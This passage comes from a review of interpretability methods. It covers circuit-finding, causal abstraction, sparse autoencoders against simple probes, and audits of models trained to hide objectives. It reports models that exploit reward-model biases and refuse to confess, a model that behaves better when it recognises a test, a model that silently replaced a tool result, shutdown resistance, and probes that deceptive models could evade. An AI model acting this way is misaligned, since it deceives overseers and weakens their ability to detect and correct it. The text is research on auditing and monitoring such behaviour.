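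Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that several mechanisms for one task coexist in the same model. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty on reusing the first circuit's edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both were 100% accurate, and they shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The search also found a circuit with just three edges, but for each of those edges, there were still good circuits that did not use it.

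The experiment's own figures give a reason to doubt that B is a working alternative in the full model. Removing A from that model cut accuracy to about 46%, although more than 90% of B's edges were still in place. If B worked there, accuracy should have stayed higher, unless the 96 shared edges are essential. The accuracy test is also lenient, because the right name only has to beat the wrong one. And a search that sets every other edge to zero may find a route that works only in the cut-down network. It is hard to believe that GPT-2 normally relies on three edges. Still, the experiment shows that a small, accurate circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour need not be the only one.

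A single task can also have more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of a task stayed faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Even similar-looking circuits can work differently. Franco and colleagues found that models reused the same components for the Mary-and-John task in several languages, but the information passed between those components often depended on the language.

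The size of the units also affects these comparisons. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits of heads and MLPs look much the same for unrelated tasks, because they contain mostly the same MLPs. Circuits of neurons differ between tasks, but also between examples of a single task.

### Testing an algorithm with causal abstraction

Researchers can't tell whether two circuits do the same thing by comparing their edges. In causal abstraction, they instead specify the algorithm the network is supposed to compute, with named intermediate variables. They then map each variable to some part of the network's activations and test this account by intervention.

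Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = i + j and then returning S + k. Suppose also that a network has two hidden units with the values i + j and k, and outputs their sum. We map S to the first unit.

An interchange intervention runs both the algorithm and the network on a base input, here (2, 3, 4), but replaces an intermediate value with the one from a source input, here (6, 1, 9). In the algorithm, we set S to its source value, 6 + 1 = 7, so the algorithm returns 7 + 4 = 11. In the network, we copy the first unit's value from the source run, and the network also outputs 11. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two answers match.

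The network from the start of this report, whose three units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, gets every sum right but fails this test. Its output copies the second unit, so changing the first unit from 5 to 7 leaves the output at 9. The test can therefore distinguish two networks that behave identically, but it requires the map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network under matching interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

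Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant really are irrelevant. If the first unit carries only i + j, then on the input (2, 3, 4) we can replace its value with the one from (1, 4, 8), or from any other input whose first two numbers add up to 5, without hurting performance. Components outside the explanation can take values from random inputs. If performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

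The full method treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A vague explanation also passes the test too easily. If we say only that the first unit depends on the whole input, we can replace the unit's value only with the same value, which changes nothing.

### Learning the map

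In a language model, a variable may lie along a direction instead of in one unit. Suppose i + j lies along (0.6, 0.8) and k along (−0.8, 0.6). The base input, with i + j = 5 and k = 4, gives the activation (−0.2, 6.4). The source input, with i + j = 7 and k = 9, gives (−3, 11). Copying either coordinate alone from the source to the base changes both variables. Copying only the part along (0.6, 0.8) gives (1, 8), which is the activation for i + j = 7 and k = 4.

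Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, finds such directions by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activations.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answer comes closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
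5. Repeat over many pairs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new ones.

Training adjusts the map to make the algorithm fit, so a high score is weaker evidence than the same score with a map chosen in advance.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it in different ways that give identical outputs. It could compute "A or B" and "not both", then require both to hold, or compute "A without B" and "B without A", then require at least one to hold.

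Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then enumerated its possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms and searched the network for places where interchange interventions gave perfect accuracy. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways.

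Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number.

These counts depend on what the researchers accepted as an explanation. Every variable was binary, and any circuit with perfect accuracy counted, whatever the rest of the network did. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a circuit had to get four answers right. A task with more varied inputs should rule out more candidates. But the problem extends beyond XOR, since Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

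### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

The maps that Méloux and colleagues tested assigned ranges of neuron values to 0 and 1. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the map be any reversible function, and proved that any algorithm then fits any network under five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The activations at every layer still distinguish every input from every other.
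- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an activation that identifies the input also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. A flexible enough map can compute those values itself, then select an activation that produces the algorithm's output. The network only has to turn that activation into the output, so the algorithm's computation happens in the map.

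Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't solve the task. On the Mary-and-John task, a map made of an eight-layer neural network reached near-perfect accuracy on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of its training, starting from random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

### Restricting the map

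The natural reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do contain such representations. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but researchers who rely on it would miss any exceptions.

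A linear map can also produce a false match. The network with units i + j, i + j + k and k failed the earlier test. On (2, 3, 4), its units hold 5, 9 and 4. A reversible linear map can describe this state by the first unit, the second minus the first, and the third, which gives 5, 4 and 4. If we change the first number to 7 and convert back, the second unit becomes 7 + 4 = 11, and so does the output. The two-step algorithm therefore passes on every input, although the output never uses the first unit, because converting back carries the change in i + j into the second unit.

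In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such false matches in language models. With a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they could make Pythia-1B seem to follow the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

Their other example is a rule that researchers might actually propose. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 to get 91. If Llama 3.1 8B uses a "carry" variable, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map found two dimensions where the swap worked. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needs them. (Self-repair could hide part of the effect.)

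Rotations aren't completely safe either, because a similar theorem covers them under stricter conditions. The subspace illusion in GPT-2 small, described earlier, is a related case. *Parasite Features* suggests checking where ordinary prompts lie. For real subject–verb agreement, prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the false matches, all the prompts lay in a neutral region between the two, and the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

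### Asking for new inputs and predictions

Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. The 2025 theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with names absent from training, accuracy was low. The requirement therefore excludes some empty matches, but only if the new inputs differ enough from the training inputs, since the parasite features also worked on prompts held out from training.

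One could also give up uniqueness and judge explanations by what they predict. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If two circuits lead to the same conclusions about everything people want to predict or control, choosing between them may not matter.

Researchers usually know only that two circuits agree on the prompts they tried. They have more reason to trust a circuit when it correctly predicts something new that competing circuits don't. For example, Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from their circuit that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. This doesn't prove that their circuit is unique, but any competing circuit now has to explain those errors too.

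### Networks with known answers

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they built themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. At each position, one such program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "xaxa", it gives 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5.

Even in the compiled model, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out. In an earlier comparison, the search used resample ablation, but the results were graded against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for searching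 and grading, all three search methods they tested found the circuit perfectly.

Compiled models can also be too easy a test for circuit-finding methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), one method got a perfect score on all four compiled tasks. But each model's weights implement only one task, so any active head is likely to be part of the circuit. *InterpBench* (2024) adds that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero and that none of their features are in superposition.

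*InterpBench* therefore provides more realistic models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the procedure starts with a compiled model, then trains a new transformer to match its answers under interchange interventions. The new model keeps the known circuit, but its weights look more like those of an ordinary model. This training also favours a single, cleanly separated mechanism, which ordinary training may not produce. Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume there is a single correct circuit.

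Hand-built examples can also show how a transcoder might find the wrong mechanism. Suppose an MLP computes the absolute values of three numbers, using separate neurons for each. Suppose also that the input (1, 1, 1) is very common. A transcoder can represent the output for this input with three latents, one per number, or with one latent that detects this exact input and writes (1, 1, 1). The single latent reconstructs the output perfectly and has a lower sparsity penalty. But an attribution graph would show the first number contributing to all three outputs, when in the MLP it affects only the first output.

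We can see this mistake only because we know how the MLP works. A method's failure on a known network is a good reason not to trust it on a larger one. Success is less informative, because large models may contain redundant routes, superposition and mixtures of mechanisms that the test networks lack. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* finds no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so researchers can't yet check directly whether a method that works on the test networks also works on a real transformer.

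## Detection, steering and audits compared with simpler tools

Nobody can yet check an explanation of a large model against its true mechanism, but people can test whether the explanation helps them do a task. A fair test also tries simpler tools on the same task. If an SAE detects harmful requests well but a linear classifier detects them better, the SAE isn't worth the extra work for that task. Most of these comparisons involve SAEs because researchers have put the most effort into them, and the results vary a lot by task.

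### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers expected SAEs to help most with unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns than one that uses every coordinate of an activation.

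The classifiers took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as input. The training set had about 4,000 prompts, with the harmful ones from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. Some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were absent from the training set.

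The study scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe scored 1.0 on new prompts similar to the training prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training prompts. Classifiers with about 20 latents fit them and worked on similar new prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage.

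Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem is that SAEs discard information useful for detection. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that the result may be evidence against sparse classifiers rather than SAEs. If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, a sparse classifier could generalise badly even with a perfect dictionary. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The reconstruction result partly supports the reply, because that probe wasn't sparse and still lost accuracy.

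### Classification on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be a task that suits linear probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, picked the best on validation data and tested it on separate data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE classifiers added to the options. This design shows what SAEs add to existing tools and prevents researchers from picking the best SAE in hindsight.

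With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This can happen because the classifier that scores best on validation data doesn't always score best on test data. The researchers then tried harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or wrong labels on up to half of the examples. SAEs didn't improve average performance in any of them.

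The SAE classifiers also did worse when the text changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC dropped to 0.64, because the latent was not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs when a classifier could use latents from every token instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues at first seemed to confirm this. On a random subset of the datasets, SAE classifiers using all tokens won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with last-token latents. But the standard classifiers still used only the last token. When they added a simple classifier that could weigh all the tokens, the SAEs' share of wins dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain came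 from a weak baseline.

SAEs were more useful for inspecting the data. In the DeepMind study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, a change that presumably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text whose activations often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. About 25% of a sample of those labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models.

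The researchers found many of the same labelling errors by reading the sentences on which a linear probe disagreed with the labels. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without labels.

### Steering on AxBench

Detection only requires that information is present in an activation, while steering tests whether a direction can change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks at two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, taken from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. In the steering task, each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

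A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any grade is zero, the score is zero. The lowest score above zero is 1, so the share of a method's attempts that score above zero cannot exceed its average score.

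The simplest steering vector in the comparison is the difference in means, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small additions to the weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. For the prompting baseline, another model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

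| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

An average of 0.165 means that when the researchers steered with the labelled latent, at most about one answer in six scored above zero on all three grades. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, and the detection scores support this. When they used labelled examples to find a better latent for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only about as good as counting words. But steering didn't improve at all, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation.

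A linear probe can detect a concept exactly but have side effects when its weights are used for steering. Suppose an activation is s(1, 0) + n(1, 1), where s is the strength of the concept and n is that of an unrelated property. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises s by 2 and also lowers n by 1. The difference in means avoids this side effect if n is equally common in both groups of texts, because it then points along (1, 0). SAEs also use different vectors for the two tasks, with encoder weights to detect a latent and decoder directions to steer with it.

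### What the reply changed

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that *AxBench* had not done SAEs justice. They kept its grading scheme but selected and labelled the latents differently:

1. They collected posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".
2. For each pair of a latent and a tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent was active predicted the tag.
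3. They dropped tags with few posts, as well as latents that did badly on a quick test of their effect on the output.
4. They kept the 50 pairs that matched best.

They then set the latent to a fixed value α at every token. If its normal value is f and its decoder direction is d, this adds (α − f)d to the activation. They tried 20 values of α for each latent and chose one by cross-validation. On several forums, the scores were close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but still below the score for prompting.

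Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all latents, and they present tuning it separately for each latent as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept, so separate tuning probably doesn't explain the difference in scores. Jørgensen and Hansen's control experiment supports this, because 100 random latents with their standard labels scored about as low as those in *AxBench*.

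The remaining factors are the choice of latents and labels. Both seem to matter, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old labels. Removing the quick test of output effects made only a modest difference, so latents that closely track a human topic often steer towards it, although correlation alone would not guarantee this.

The claim of near-parity with LoRA is weaker, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* and did not train LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

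The two papers also test different abilities. *AxBench* starts with a list of concepts and tests whether the SAE offers a way to steer towards each one. Jørgensen and Hansen search a dictionary of 131,000 latents for those that best match some tag. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that the SAE has a good latent for the particular behaviour someone needs to suppress. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and see its main value in research, where a successful intervention confirms that a label is right.

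### Whether readable latents steer better

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that latents with clear meanings also give better control. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they measured how accurately a language model could use descriptions of the latents to predict which texts activate them, and they measured steering with *AxBench* scores.

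The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative for SAEs with about 520 active latents per token. The figures for each sparsity level are uncertain because each is based on only 15 SAEs.

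To find better latents for steering, Wang and colleagues also amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing latents with a large effect improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was close to zero.

A readable description of a latent is a weak reason to expect that the latent can control the model's behavior, so a safety team that wants to steer a model should select latents by their effects. A latent that steers strongly may also lack a description good enough for people to predict what else it will change.

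### Concepts that nobody has specified

A linear probe or a difference in means needs examples of the target, so someone must already know what to look for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that SAEs are a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but that people who already know their target are better off building a dataset for it. The discoveries it credits to this kind of method include representations of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and signs that a model plans ahead.

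OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a good example of the exploratory use. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. One latent that became more active responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards this "toxic persona" latent made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

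This gave the researchers a hypothesis they might not have formed from the insecure code alone, which they then tested with interventions. Repairing the model didn't require the latent, since further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. The SAE was therefore most useful for explaining the problem, and perhaps for noticing it early.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. The profession classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* was meant to be an example of such a case. The researchers removed its dependence on gender without labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

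Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also does well on this task. Marks accepts that this makes the success less impressive, and is less confident that the method will work on harder cases. The conceptual argument still holds, because other unwanted cues may not have obvious words to delete, as gender does. One sceptic doubted that the problem would arise often, since people with the resources for interpretability research could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

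### Audits of models with hidden objectives

An audit tests discovery more directly, because the auditors don't know in advance what they should find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported the best-known audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Like the model that Lindsey and colleagues examined with attribution graphs, their model was trained to secretly exploit the biases of reward models. Four human teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.

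Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, failed.

The successful teams had two advantages at once, so their success doesn't show that SAEs made the difference. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, was a good baseline in this game. He concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. The experiment is better evidence for giving auditors deep access than for any one technique. An outside auditor without the training data would depend more on the model's internals. In that setting, natural language autoencoders helped AI auditors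 with a similar model, though most attempts still failed.

One model with one hidden objective is also a small sample. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public version of the model so that others could test their methods on it. Anthropic's *AuditBench* then provided 56 fine-tuned models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Some behaviours show up in most conversations, while others are biases that appear only in particular contexts. All the models were trained not to confess when asked.

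The auditor in this benchmark is an AI agent, and researchers can change its tools and measure how often it identifies the hidden behaviour. SAEs and other tools that read the target model's internals sometimes helped. But the agent did best with tools that needed no access to the internals, especially those that used another model to write many varied prompts for the target. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent, so an auditing tool needs to be tested with whoever will use it.

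Tests on these models may favour prompting, because their developers trained them to show each behaviour in response to some kinds of text. A model that misbehaves only under conditions nobody thinks to try would be harder to catch by prompting. Still, anyone who proposes a white-box audit should show that it finds something persistent prompting would miss.

### Interpretability before a release

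Developers have also used these methods when deciding how to describe a new model's risks. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

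The intervention changed the conclusion, because without it readers might have taken 0% as a measure of how the model would behave in ordinary use. The 8% isn't a precise estimate of that behavior either, because the vector only partly removed the recognition and may have had side effects. DeepMind's researchers call the difficulty of ruling out such side effects a core problem for this kind of test.

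The most effective tool was one of the simplest, a vector that the researchers derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, which fits the earlier comparisons, because the researchers already had a clear target and could write examples of it.

When Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian, natural language autoencoders pointed the researchers to faulty training examples, which is evidence that can guide a repair. When the model silently replaced a tool result, the autoencoders supported a more innocent reading of that one transcript, but didn't show how often the model deceives people.

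Other developers' examples also tend to involve simple methods. When DeepMind researchers studied why a model resisted being shut down, they looked for small changes to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also used activation probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. The paper introduces new probes because existing ones failed on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 in one study may therefore still fail in a product.

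### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change direction. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, and judged its progress mainly by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called this a significant tactical mistake. Nobody could say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error would make possible, whereas one experiment on harmful prompts refuted a prediction the team had cared about.

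The team now starts with a safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it, such as stopping a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. It tries prompting, probes and steering vectors first, and develops something more complicated only if these fail. The team still allows for open-ended exploration, but recommends a time limit and a practical test at the end. It also warns against optimising too hard for the stand-in task. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

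The best argument for this approach is that researchers could correct a misleading safety result for Sonnet 4.5 while understanding very little of how the model worked. The team also doubts that complete reverse engineering is within reach, because self-repair obscures the effects of interventions, dictionaries keep leaving errors, and models now act over long sequences of steps with outside tools. It says that others should judge such work by what it achieves on practical tasks, but not that they should stop trying.

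*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. It compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing out one value at a time. Each test gives a little information, and a programmer can hold on to a wrong assumption for a long time. A debugger shows the program's state directly. Similar access to a model's internals could matter a great deal when two explanations predict the same behaviour and one of them is that the model is scheming.

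The essay's other main argument, about future models, is that a developer who doesn't know why a steering vector works can't tell when it will stop working. One reader replied that if developers keep changing a model until a probe detects no deception, they may end up with a model that deceives in a way the probe can't detect. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead, and might be harder to fool.

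The essay also argues that ambitious research can get feedback. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from their explanations, or ablate everything outside a circuit, and measure how much performance drops. By the essay's own account, every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows that the field is far from the understanding the argument relies on.

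Another reply is that the goal may be impossible, because a model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind, and a fully reliable answer to even one question would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. According to the essay, full understanding may not be possible, but the potential payoff is large enough to justify trying. Under its proposal, researchers would start with a model as small as GPT-1, from 2018, and apply what they learn to larger ones.

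Much of the disagreement is about time. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the chance that AI reaches human-level generality in two to five years. Fully understanding GPT-1 would not help much with a release decision in that period, unless AI systems can speed up the rest of the work. But if probes and steering vectors stop working on more capable models, research started only then would probably come too late.

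## How much detail and coverage a safety decision needs

Google DeepMind's team did not know how low an SAE's reconstruction error needs to be. No single figure suits every decision, because people use explanations for different purposes. A tool that misses most problems can still give researchers a valuable hint to check the training data, but they need a tool that misses almost no problems to claim that a model has no hidden tendency to sabotage its developers.

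What an explanation offers to a decision can be called its resolution. It has four parts, and researchers can measure each of them.

- **Fineness** is how narrow a concept or mechanism the units can separate. One test is to list known concepts and check which ones have their own latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE.
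- **Coverage** is how much of the computation the units account for, either for one behaviour or for the whole model. The compute measure that gave 10% for an SAE on GPT-4 is one version.
- **Prediction** is how well the explanation forecasts the effects of interventions that nobody used to build it. A useful baseline is the error from predicting no change at all.
- **Stability** is whether another random seed, another set of prompts or a later version of the model leads to the same explanation.

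A method can do well on one requirement and badly on another. A model's own neurons cover everything its MLPs compute and don't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary, but a short description of a neuron may predict its weaker activations poorly. A linear probe may track one concept reliably while covering almost nothing else.

### Three decisions

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A slightly different split is more useful for interpretability, because an audit can end with either a lead worth following or a claim that there is nothing to find, and these need very different evidence.

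| | Opening an investigation | Running a monitor | Certifying that a disposition is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fineness | Readable enough to suggest an experiment | One signal for the target, readable or not | Fine enough to separate a rare disposition from harmless neighbours |
| Coverage | One lucky find is enough | The target, in all the traffic the monitor sees | Every route by which the model could produce the behaviour |
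| Prediction | Researchers can check the lead afterwards | Known rates of misses and false alarms on real traffic | Correct forecasts for situations nobody has tried |
| Stability | Hardly matters | Rechecked whenever the model or its users change | Holds across seeds, inputs and versions of the model |

The researchers trying to explain Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers needed the readouts of its activations only to decide where to look, and a wrong lead would just have wasted some of their time.

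Monitoring requires less understanding than an investigation but much more reliability. People can use a probe without knowing why it works, as long as its error rates hold up on the inputs it receives, though this is often uncertain. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

Certification is the only one of the three that involves a claim about inputs nobody has seen, and it's demanding in all four respects. The rough calculations below illustrate how demanding it is, using convenient numbers rather than estimates for any real model.

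### The price of a rare concept

Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own latents. A concept that occurs once in N tokens needed a dictionary with roughly N live latents. If that pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens will need about a billion.

Their largest SAE had about 12 million working latents, and a dictionary with a billion would have 84 times as many. If training compute grows with width to the power 1.65, as Gao and colleagues' results on GPT-4 imply, the larger dictionary would need about 1,500 times the compute for one layer. Data would also be a problem, because the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used would contain the concept only about 40 times.

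This extrapolates far beyond what anyone has measured, and it may be too pessimistic. A rare disposition could be a combination of common concepts. For example, a plan to hide a weakness from a code reviewer might appear as latents for "security flaw", "concealment" and "reviewer" active together, and a much smaller dictionary could contain all three. But someone would then have to know which combination matters, and 10 million latents form about 50 trillion pairs.

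People who can write examples of the concept can train a probe instead of using the huge dictionary. Someone who wants to certify that a model has no dangerous disposition of any kind needs the billion latents because they don't know what to look for.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose researchers plant hidden objectives in 60 models and their tool finds every one. If the tool misses a share m of such models, and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

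(1 − m)⁶⁰.

For m = 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%. A perfect score therefore only shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 models with no misses.

Independent tests are hard to get. *AuditBench*, the largest of the test collections described earlier, has 56 models but only 14 different hidden behaviours. If a tool that finds a behaviour in one model always finds it in the other models that have it, then a perfect score on all 56 counts as only 14 independent tests and puts an upper bound of about 19% on the miss rate.

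False alarms matter most for monitors, because monitors check a huge number of conversations and most are harmless. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one conversation in a million, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A million conversations then produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 167 hours for each real case, which is about a month of one person's work.

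A second check with a 0.1% false alarm rate would bring this down to about one false alarm per true case, if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to fiction about sabotage, the second removes few of those false alarms. Raising an alarm only when both checks agree also misses more real cases. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of real cases would together catch 81%.

Whether a monitor is usable depends on its false alarm rate at the threshold that catches enough real cases. An AUROC like the probe's 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts doesn't settle this, because it averages over all possible thresholds and the developer has to pick one.

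### Long explanations

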